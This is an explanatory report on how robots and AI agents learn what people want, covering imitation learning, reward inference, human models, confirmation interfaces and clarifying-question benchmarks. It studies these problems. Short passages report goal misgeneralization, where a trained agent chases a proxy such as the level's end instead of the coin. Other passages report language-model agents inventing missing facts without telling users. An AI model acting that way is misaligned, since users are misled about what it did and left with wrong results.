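A requester who can't write a formula for fetching a key can usually fetch it, or guide the robot's arm to it, while the robot records. A careful person will steer round the glass without having to mention it. In a teaching game between people, *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that demonstrations were more robust than language when teacher and learner perceived things differently, but were less likely to convey nuance.

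However, the recording contains everything the person did, and only some of that was part of the task. Suppose the requester takes the shed key from hook 3, carries it round the glass and drops it in the tray. The robot could copy the movements, or it could work out their purpose and find its own way to achieve it.

### Copying and inferring

Engineers call the first approach behavioural cloning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the recording as a set of pairs, each containing what the sensors picked up at one moment and what the demonstrator did then. A network learns to predict the action from the observation, and when the robot runs, it performs the predicted action. Cloning belongs at level 0 because it has no variable for what the demonstrator wanted, although a network trained on one person's demonstrations will reproduce some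 of that person's habits.

The second approach is inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each thing that might happen, so it states a goal in a form that a planner can use. The robot looks for numbers that would make the demonstration sensible, then plans its own way to a high total. This attributes a goal to the demonstrator, which is level 2, so a ban starting at level 2 would forbid inverse reinforcement learning but allow cloning.

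If somebody moves the shed key to hook 1, a robot that has correctly inferred the goal "shed key in the tray" will go to hook 1, while a clone may well reach for hook 3.

### What copying leaves open

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but only the first sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after braking. The second network, with the dashboard blacked out, has to learn to brake when a pedestrian is in front of the car, and it drives well.

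That car is imaginary, but de Haan and colleagues point to similar results from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it averaged more collisions when it drove (6.5 compared with 3.4).

Researchers disagree about why this happens. De Haan and colleagues think the network mistakes an effect of the driver's action for its cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) replies that cloning would find the right rule if it observed every variable and had unlimited recordings of every kind of situation. It attributes the failure to the difference between the situations in the recordings and those the robot's own actions lead to. Under both explanations, the recordings fitted two rules and the network learned the wrong one.

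As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can act on many guesses about what caused the expert's actions, then testing the guesses. The robot can either ask the expert what to do in situations where the guesses would lead to the most different actions, or try out the guesses and keep those that score well. The second method requires someone to have already defined what counts as a good score.

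Writing down the score correctly may not be enough either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program by trial and error, without demonstrations, to collect a coin in a simple video game. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for a program to find them anywhere.

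In another test by Langosco and colleagues, a program trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of trials. This was a mistake only if the trainers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training had not distinguished between the two. Similarly, a robot that has only seen people fetch red keys with round heads cannot tell from those examples whether to fetch a red key with a square head or a blue key with a round head.

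### Telling a trained robot which task to do

Most robots that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements learn largely by cloning. Their training data pairs each demonstration with a sentence, such as "put the bottle in the basket", that is supposed to select the task later. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that it often doesn't. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the target named in the instruction, the robots it tested carried out the original task in nearly every run. *LangForce* (2026) trained a network without instructions that still succeeded in 44.6% of runs on a set of 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a network called π0 completed 26% of its tasks when the only instruction was a generic command such as "do something".

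These robots could guess the task from the scene. *APT* (2026) explains why training encourages this. Let v be the view from the camera, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H measure uncertainty. If the view nearly gives the instruction away, so that H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε, then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side measures how much the words help predict the action once the network has the picture. Suppose 99 of every 100 recordings at a certain shelf come with "fetch the red key" and one comes with "fetch the blue key". The words can then add at most about 0.08 bits, compared with up to one bit if the two requests were equally common. A network that ignores the words is simpler and has almost as low a training loss, so training tends to produce it.

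*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) separated two versions of the fault in six such networks. The researchers first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one without changing the instruction. Five of the networks almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. The researchers then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three networks still went to the usual place for that scene. The other three, including π0.5 in most runs, responded to the new instruction but went to where the newly requested object had been during training.

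π0.5 had in fact located the moved object. Inside the network, the object's name was linked to the right part of the image, but a more direct route from the instruction to the movements usually overrode this. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route, reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64 in 200 runs, on a stricter count. In the original scenes the robot hardly needed that route, and reached the object in 199 of 200 runs without it. A test in familiar scenes would therefore have missed the fault entirely. Weakening the direct route and strengthening the other one raised the success rate on a wider set of moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, which still leaves most attempts failing.

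More varied data and more detailed instructions seem to help more. In April 2026, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π0.7, a newer model in its π series (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The network can receive the overall task, the next step, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Cloning alone cannot identify which parts of a recording the demonstrator would rather have done differently. During training, the labels record how well each attempt went, so the network can learn from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. In use, the operator always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

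Ai and colleagues also tested requests that contradict the data. In their recordings, people clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier networks when asked to do the reverse. It needed the pictures to succeed at moving food from the microwave to the fridge, because it had only seen the opposite. A person can also coach it through an unfamiliar job one step at a time, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the recorded steps can then be used to train a second network to give the same instructions. Ai and colleagues report success rates above 90% for many familiar tasks and of 60–80% for new ones.

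*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a general-purpose AI agent to turn videos, pictures and instructions into a written definition of the task, including its constraints and a test for completion. A second agent reads the definition and operates the robot. People could check the definition before the robot moves. But the agent that interprets the videos has learned from human text, as has π0.7, so neither is clearly at level 0.

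### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Inferring the goal should avoid the trouble with moved objects, but a demonstration fits many goals. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and found that any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of them gives zero reward to everything, so fetching a key is as good as any other action. They suggest choosing a function that makes the observed behaviour score as far above the alternatives as possible, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but doesn't come from the data.

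More data removes some of the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what remains after unlimited demonstrations, assuming the robot knows how the demonstrator chooses. For example, the robot might know that the demonstrator usually takes the best action and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Two kinds of ambiguity then remain, besides ambiguity about rewards for things that can't happen.

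The first comes from adding points for entering a situation and taking them away for leaving it. If R is the true reward function, Φ(s) is any number attached to situation s, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 for later rewards, then

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

produces the same behaviour as R. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting point, so no route gains on any other. This ambiguity is harmless.

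Reward functions that fit the same demonstrations equally well can lead a robot to act differently in a new setting. Suppose that reaching across a shelf knocks over a glass half the time. One reward function gives 10 points if the glass stands and −10 if it falls, and another gives 0 either way. Both average 0, so no number of demonstrations of this movement can distinguish them. On a wobblier shelf, where the glass falls nine times in ten, the first averages −8 and the second still averages 0, so a robot that had learned the second would reach straight across.

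Both functions lead to the same best plan as long as the robot stays in the same surroundings, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of these ambiguities don't matter in that case. They also prove that if the consequences of actions change, the demonstrations may put no limit on the average reward for the actions affected. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on what an action leads to, as it does with the glass. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward function, again assuming a demonstrator who errs in a known, random way.

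People don't err in a known, random way, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) doesn't assume they do. It models behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If the requester always takes the shed key, they may want it and choose well, want to avoid it and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and take it anyway. Watching them in more places doesn't help, because the same three explanations fit whatever they do there.

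Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Explanations like the three above are among the shortest, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. A realistic account, with ordinary wants and human failings, is longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner in that account gives another of about the same length, in which the person hates everything they seem to like. The argument isn't fully formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the right account the shortest.

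Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot learning from demonstrations needs assumptions about the demonstrator that it can't learn by watching. One example, which is usually true, is that people mostly take the key they want. But any such assumption is a small model of the demonstrator's mind, and engineers have to choose it.

### The grass and the pavement

One choice is whether to assume that the demonstrator is simply doing the job or trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when the robot can't tell. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed and has to learn from one demonstration whether the grass is allowed too. A literal person wants to get to the other side. If the grass is allowed, they are equally likely to take either route, and if it isn't, they take the pavement. A pedagogic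 person wants the robot to learn the rule, so they walk on the grass whenever it is allowed.

The robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, Bayes' rule gives

P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3.

If the robot assumes a pedagogic person, the chance of seeing the pavement when grass is allowed is 0, so it puts the chance that grass is allowed at 0. Milli and Dragan call the first robot literal and the second pedagogic. The literal robot still infers a goal, which is level 2. The pedagogic robot represents a person who chooses actions for their effect on the robot's conclusions, which is level 4. *Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, also treats such demonstrations as an exercise of theory of mind.

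Either robot can be wrong about the person. If a pedagogic person takes the pavement, the literal robot is left with unnecessary doubt. If a literal person takes the pavement on a whim, the pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, though it may not be.

How much these errors matter depends on what the robot does next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it must then cross by itself. Walking on the grass earns 3 points if that is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't, while the pavement earns 0. If the probability that grass is allowed is 1/3, walking on it has an expected score of 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, so the literal robot always does so. The pedagogic robot walks on the grass only after seeing the person do so.

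| Person | Robot | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, with ties allowed, in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff, which includes the assistance games that researchers use to study robots serving people. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff. The claim is that

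U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁),

and the proof takes one step for each sign:

1. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help.
2. H₁ is a person who has adapted to R₀ and does at least as well with it as H₀ did.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help.

Taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher, provided two conditions hold. The teacher must do no worse than someone who isn't trying to teach, but needn't be perfect. The robot must respond perfectly to the person it assumes, which requires an accurate model of that person.

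### The test on sixty people

Milli and Dragan then used data that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected online for *Showing versus doing* (2016). Sixty participants moved across a board of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. Some played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch their moves and then play on a different board, and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles, which a player trying only to reach the goal quickly has no reason to do.

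The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions each person had. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do better than the literal robot with people who are teaching, but the literal robot did slightly better. That difference wasn't significant, so the safest reading is that assuming the person was teaching didn't help the robot, even when the assumption was true.

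The pedagogic robot did outperform the literal one when simulated teachers behaved exactly as the pedagogic model predicts, so the real teachers must have departed from that model. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model better described 89.7% of the people playing for themselves, while the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those teaching. Some people who were supposed to teach apparently just played. When 30% of the simulated teachers just played, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

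This is evidence for a shallower mind model, not for having none, because even the literal robot attributes a goal to the person and assumes that people mostly act to achieve their goals. Milli and Dragan didn't test a clone. Their robots also had a complete list of eight possible goals, and nobody can supply such a list for a kitchen. The participants believed they were teaching a person and might have taught a robot differently.

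### Better predictions, worse inferences

To give the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They also show that a better predictor can make the guesses worse. Their example uses abstract symbols, but it works just as well with a person who sets off for the desk or the shed while the robot sees only the first step.

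| Destination | Trips | First step left | First step straight | First step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A has all these proportions right. Model B has the desk right but swaps the last two figures for the shed, so it expects four straight starts and two to the right. A predicts first steps better, giving the nine trips four times the probability that B does. Now suppose the robot has to guess the destination from the first step, starting from even odds. Under both models, a left start means the desk and a right start means the shed. After a straight start, A gives the shed a probability of 1/2 and B gives it 2/3. Two of the three straight starts led to the shed, so B infers the destination better, with a 4/27 probability of getting all three right, compared with 1/8 for A.

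A scores high partly because it predicts how often people bound for the shed step right, which doesn't affect the guess. The guess depends only on the starting odds and on how the chances of the same step compare between destinations. The even starting odds were wrong here, since the shed was twice as popular, and B's mistake happened to cancel that error. With the right starting odds, A would also have given 2/3. A robot's designers will rarely know all their errors well enough to tell which ones cancel.

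Simple assumptions can also go badly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with systematic failings and compared a robot that knew the failing with one that, like the literal robot, assumed only random mistakes. The wrong assumption reduced the robot's accuracy far more than the failings themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further off, and a robot that assumes random mistakes concludes that the large one can't be worth much more to them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case a small error in the model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the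 model, so better models are worth having.

A learner can also benefit from assuming that its demonstrator is teaching when that is true. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained artificial teachers to choose demonstrations that made the goal clear, and artificial learners to interpret them. These pairs learned faster than pairs without either kind of training, especially from few demonstrations. This result fits Milli and Dragan's ranking, which puts the matched pedagogic pair first, but it can't show whether people teach as consistently as the artificial teachers did.

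The teacher alone may be able to provide much of the benefit. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe a table with a green and a red block close together and a blue one further away. Someone who wants the blue block next to the green one could push it there, but it would also end up near the red one, and the learner couldn't tell which of the two mattered. Moving the green block to the blue one removes the doubt, even for a learner that takes every demonstration literally. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may therefore be better, if people find them easier to teach. The requester would still have to know which other interpretations the robot was considering, and a demonstration doesn't reveal them.

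## Interfaces that show what the machine has understood, and clarifying questions

Someone who demonstrates a task to a robot can't tell from the demonstration which other interpretations the robot is considering. A legible interface, such as a screen that lights up one of the keys, shows at least the interpretation the robot has chosen, so the person can correct it.

This works because the requester already knows what they want. The machine displays a reading of the request, the requester compares it with their intention, and the machine acts on the answer. The machine can stay at level 0 because it needs no representation of the requester's goals or beliefs. If the answer is no, it rules out that reading and displays another. With three keys, it needs at most two answers, because two refusals leave only one key.

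However, the display has to show different readings of a request differently. If the requester asks for "the red key" and the robot replies "fetching the red key", the requester will approve the reply whichever key the robot has selected, because it fits all three. A light over hook 3 would identify the selected key. The table lists the main forms of display, each with a mistake it would probably not reveal.

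| Form | What happens with the keys | A mistake it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking or pointing | The requester taps the shed key in a camera image. | The robot takes the right key to the wrong place. |
| Reading the command back | The robot says "the key on hook 3, to the hall table". | Someone has hung the keys on the wrong hooks. |
| Asking "this one?" | The robot points at a key and waits. | The arm will hit the glass on the way. |
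| Editable plan | A screen lists the steps, and the requester can change them. | A step reads well, but the robot will carry it out differently. |
| Translated specification | A screen lists the objects and conditions in the formula. | The formula lacks a condition that nobody thought of. |

A machine can ask a clarifying question only if it detects that a request is ambiguous. If it also displays its interpretation of every request, the person has a chance to notice misreadings that the machine did not detect. The guest who uses "the red key" for a key on a different hook would get no question, but might still see the wrong key light up.

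### Asking which object

*Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018) describes INGRESS, a robot system that follows spoken instructions to pick up and move household objects. One neural network describes each object in the camera image, and the system compares these descriptions with what the person said. If several objects fit, a second network describes how they are arranged, as in "bottle on the left". If more than one object still fits, the robot points at one of them and asks a question such as "do you mean this blue cup?" The person can answer yes or no, or give a correction such as "no, the red cup".

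The first network learned from about 4.3 million human-written descriptions, so it contains a lot of information about how people describe things. But INGRESS interprets each description literally, even though it can generate questions. It treats every object as equally likely to be the target before it processes the description, and it doesn't model why the speaker chose those words.

Sixteen people tested the questions, eight with INGRESS and eight with a simpler robot that pointed at one object after another, asking "do you mean this object?" and accepting only yes or no. Each person worked through ten scenes, in which an average of three objects fitted the instruction. INGRESS asked 1.16 questions per scene, compared with 1.91 for the simpler robot, and completed tasks 1.6 times as fast. Participants rated how well the robot communicated what information it needed at 4.4 out of 5 for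 INGRESS and 1.6 for the simpler robot. Everyone in both groups eventually got the right object.

The experiment probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Participants had to choose an object the robot had not picked, so its first guess was always wrong, which is when a correction like "no, the red cup" is useful. If the first guess is right, either robot needs only one question. The participants also knew they had to correct the robot, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence that people notice mistakes they aren't expecting.

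In about 79% of the corrections, people copied the form of the robot's question. If it asked about "this apple on the bottom right", they tended to answer "no, the apple on the top left", and a few said they would not have used such a description otherwise. People can therefore learn from a question which words the robot can handle, without being given a list. INGRESS had trouble with cluttered scenes, brand names and counting, as in "the third cup". In one scene its description didn't distinguish between the cups, but its pointing did.

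Some questions narrow the choice faster than others. The usual measure is information gain, which is the uncertainty before the question minus the expected uncertainty after it. With N equally likely objects, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, or about 1.58 bits for three keys. Asking about colour gains nothing, because all three keys are red. Asking whether the key has a brass tag separates one key from the other two. A third of the time no uncertainty remains, and two-thirds of the time one bit remains, so the expected remaining uncertainty is two-thirds of a bit and the gain is about 0.92 bits. Asking for the hook number gains all 1.58 bits, but only if the requester knows it.

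Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, designed a program to address this last difficulty. It asks about the feature with the highest information gain and breaks ties using a ranking of how easily people remember each feature. The ranking came from a survey of 1,200 people, who generally put printed text and colour near the top and material and size near the bottom. On 120 scenes from a university campus, people's answers to the program's questions identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when an AI model wrote its own questions freely and 73.7% when the model had to ask about a single feature but chose the feature itself. People also found the program's questions the easiest to answer.

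The program has no model of the person it is asking, because the survey covers people in general and the designers fixed the ranking in advance. Although the test assumed that the robot had detected every object correctly and used only cases that one good question could settle, about one exchange in nine failed. Terashima and colleagues point out that KnowNo, a well-known 2023 method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, assumes that the person always answers correctly.

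### Showing a whole plan

A request with several steps needs a fuller display. The robot system LIMP shows the requester a translated specification before it acts. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes the process:

1. A language model translates the instruction into a temporal logic formula. Each object in the formula has a description, such as the whiteboard in front of the green plush toy.
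2. The system lists these objects and asks "Does this match your intention?" It then does the same with the sequence of subgoals. If the requester explains a mistake, the language model writes a new formula.
3. Vision models look for the objects in photographs that the robot has already taken, and fixed rules about positions discard the ones that don't fit their descriptions.
4. A planner works out a route and a series of actions that satisfy the formula.

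Fixed rules also translate the subgoals into English, so the text can't differ in meaning from the formula, as a summary by a second language model might. The English is stilted. For example, the first subgoal for bringing the toy to the whiteboard is to be near the toy and not have picked it up.

In five real environments, LIMP produced a successful plan for 118 of 150 instructions, or 79%, before anyone corrected it. Its language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better. Quartey reports that corrections through the dialogue raised the success rate within a few exchanges. Corrections therefore help when people make them, but people have a poor record at checking formulas, so they may not always make the corrections that are needed.

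LIMP determines whether one object is in front of another from the starting point of the robot's map, so a requester standing on the other side of the toy might mean a different whiteboard. The wording of the dialogue would not reveal this, because it would describe either whiteboard as "in front of" the toy. A three-dimensional view that shows where LIMP has located each object could reveal it. But users of the tested system could not correct a wrongly identified object in that view, although such errors were the main source of failure at this step.

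LIMP can also display a specification that it cannot carry out. According to *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024), which introduced LIMP, the system can translate instructions with no end point, but its planner handles only those that a finite series of events can satisfy. "Always keep the glass upright" would have to become something like "keep the glass upright until the key is in the tray". The system also assumes that nothing has moved since the robot mapped the room.

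Software agents can display their plans as lists of steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people check and edit such lists. Its 248 participants used an agent for six simulated tasks, including changing money, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Three of the six plans were flawed. Half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps before the agent started. Separately, half could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan.

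The money-changing plan shows the problem most clearly. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80–89% said they trusted it to give the right result, but it never did. Among those who could edit it, the success rate was only 10–13%. The steps were in plain English, but the mistake was in how the agent would carry them out.

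Editing also lowered the quality of all three plans that were already correct, and average quality across all six tasks fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Checking individual actions helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from about 5% to 22%, but most participants still ended up with the wrong trip. Taking part in both stages also increased participants' mental load.

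The agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model now, and participants earned only five pence for each good plan or correct result. People might check more carefully with their own money at stake. But a better agent would make fewer mistakes, so people might be less inclined to look for them. He et al. think that plausible plans mislead people into trusting the agent. A robot's question "This one?" is easier to check than a plan, because the requester has only one thing to look at and can recognise a mistake without knowing how the robot works.

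Some interfaces let people change more than a single plan. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) found that trained AI teammates had scored well mainly by acting independently and could not adapt to strategies people preferred. The paper therefore introduced a teammate that follows a tree of rules. Users can read and rewrite these rules, which gives them more control but also more to check.

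A list of steps doesn't show what the steps will do to other objects, and a picture of the expected result shows those side effects only if the machine has predicted them. Quartey's thesis describes a second system, REALM, that can produce such a picture. It keeps a detailed three-dimensional model of a scene and predicts how the scene will look after the robot moves something. In the prediction, only the object named in the plan moves, so if the robot were about to knock over a vase while fetching a ball, the picture would still show the vase standing.

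### When a question is worth asking

Asking about every missing detail would be tiresome, and a default such as "repeat the last colour" is often right. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when to rely on such a default. In its benchmark, Build What I Mean, a model builds structures from coloured blocks for two simulated speakers. In each session, the model receives 20 instructions from one speaker and then 20 from the other. Of these 40 instructions, 24 leave out either the colour or the number of blocks.

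When an instruction leaves out a detail, the default is to match the structure built just before. If the instruction is to stack three blue blocks and then "two blocks" beside them, the two should also be blue. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only when this default is right. The other, Literal Lisa, leaves out details just as often, but the default is wrong for 8 of her 12 underspecified instructions. The model sees the correct structure after each attempt, so it can learn how the two speakers differ.

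A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction for 5 points, and the answer is always correct. If p is the chance that the default is wrong, using it earns an average of

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p.

Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it is better whenever p is more than 1/4. Since p is 0 for Pia and 2/3 for Lisa, the best simple rule is to ask Lisa and never Pia.

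The scores in the next table were calculated for this report and do not appear in Bila and colleagues' paper. The first four rows assume that the builder makes no other mistakes. The last three combine each model's published accuracy with the number of questions it asked.

| Builder | Questions per session | Wrong structures per session | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0 | 8 | 240 |
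| Ask whenever a detail is missing | 24 | 0 | 280 |
| Use the default until it fails, then ask that speaker | about 10.6 | 1 | about 327 |
| Ask only Lisa | 12 | 0 | 340 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 10.75 | about 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.75 | 5.75 | about 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 4.25 | about 225 |

A builder that gets everything right without asking scores the maximum of 400. A builder that asks only Lisa, for example, scores 160 for the 16 complete instructions, 120 for Pia's incomplete ones and 60 for Lisa's. To follow that rule, the builder must know from the start which speaker is unreliable. The rule in the third row doesn't require this, and its score is an average over random orders of Lisa's instructions. Under that rule, the builder gets one of Lisa's structures wrong, usually on her first or second incomplete instruction, and then asks her about every later omission.

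GPT-5.1 was 73.1% accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 89.4%. All three scored lower than a builder that always used the default and never misplaced a block. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every omission, 11.75 times per session with Pia and 12 with Lisa, and still built some structures wrongly. Claude asked 8.5 times per session with Pia and 9.5 with Lisa. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.1 but scored lower because it lost points for asking so many questions it didn't need.

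Some of the models distinguished between the speakers in a separate experiment, where they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On underspecified instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were about 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's were about 0.3 lower, and Claude's differed by only 0.1. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap but produced no questions for Lisa. When prompted afterwards to compare the speakers, the models described Lisa as leaving out more information, although both had left out the same amount.

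People did adjust their questions. In an earlier study with the same instructions, participants who asked any questions asked them on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered.

The question averages seem to come from only four sessions per model, and all three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the rule the models failed to follow is simple. A robot can track how often the default was wrong for each speaker, and ask when the share exceeds one in four. Each answer also shows whether the default would have been right, so the tally stays current while the robot is asking. This is a level 1 record, like the count kept for Ana and Ben. If a ban covered even these records, the robot would have to treat both speakers alike, and its best score would fall from 340 to 280.

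The benchmark may make mind models look less useful than they are. It gives the builder no obvious clue to which of Lisa's omissions follow the default, so even an accurate model of her beliefs might not help the builder identify them. If her omissions had a cause that the builder could work out, like Ana's drawing, a mind model might let it skip questions that it would still have to ask if it relied on a tally.

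The threshold of one in four also depends on the points. If a correct result earns a points, a mistake loses b and a question loses c, asking is better when the chance of a mistake, p, is more than c/(a + b). If a mistake lost 90 points instead of 10, the robot should ask when p was above 5%. Somebody has to set these penalties, but they don't have to set them separately for every requester.

The threshold for asking rises if asking can lead to the wrong result. If q is the chance that asking leads to the right result, asking scores better on the benchmark when p is more than 1.25 − q. Terashima's program had a success rate of 88.5%, which raises the threshold from 25% to about 37%. The worst method in that test had a success rate of 73.7%, which raises it to about 51%, so a robot that asks poor questions should usually rely on its default.

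### Mistakes that nobody notices

A tally helps only if the machine detects that a detail is missing, and some gaps are harder to spot than a missing colour. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes requests whose words allow several readings from requests that are clear but lack facts needed to solve them. Missing facts are harder to spot because nothing in the wording points to them. Users rarely know which facts the machine lacks, and it may fill the gap with a guess without telling them.

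*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four leading models ask questions in 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. When facts were missing, the models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The models could ask for information, but they uncovered only 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan. They also uncovered 32–41% of similarly worded facts that made no difference, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones.

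*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two other studies with similar results. In one, ten language models consistently asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation. In the other, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a model to do better by rewarding it for how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer:

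log P(answer | request, reply) − log P(answer | request).

A second reward taught the model to ask only when the request was ambiguous. The trained model did better than the strongest existing method on three tests. But someone must first label each training request with the right answer and whether it is ambiguous, which is hard to do for things people forget to mention.

A machine that does not model the requester's mind could use a checklist. Before fetching anything, the robot would need to know which object to bring, where to put it and whether to keep clear of anything on the way, and it would ask about any item left blank. Asking what to keep clear of might save the glass. However, the checklist covers only what engineers thought to include, and the requester has to be able to answer the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software agents, found that people can answer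 questions about behaviour they can observe, but not about internal details they have no reason to know, so "Should the glass stay where it is?" is a better question than "What is the minimum clearance?"

A system that shows how it interpreted every request doesn't need to detect gaps, but people can overlook mistakes in what they see. In *Navigating to Success in Multi-Modal Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2023) had ten people explore a house through a distant robot, using a map that filled in as the robot moved and photographs they could request. Counting doorways was part of their job, but on average they counted only 69% of the doorways in the areas the robot had scanned. They had a time limit, but a requester who is busy with something else may look even less carefully.

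In the same study, a person told the robot to move to the right side of an orange cone. The robot replied that it wouldn't fit but could move further to the right, and asked if that was okay. A hidden human operator wrote the reply, so it isn't evidence of what a machine can do. But a simple rule could produce a similar reply by proposing the nearest free spot whenever the robot can't reach the requested one. The robot can detect that problem from its own measurements, without knowing why the person wants it there.

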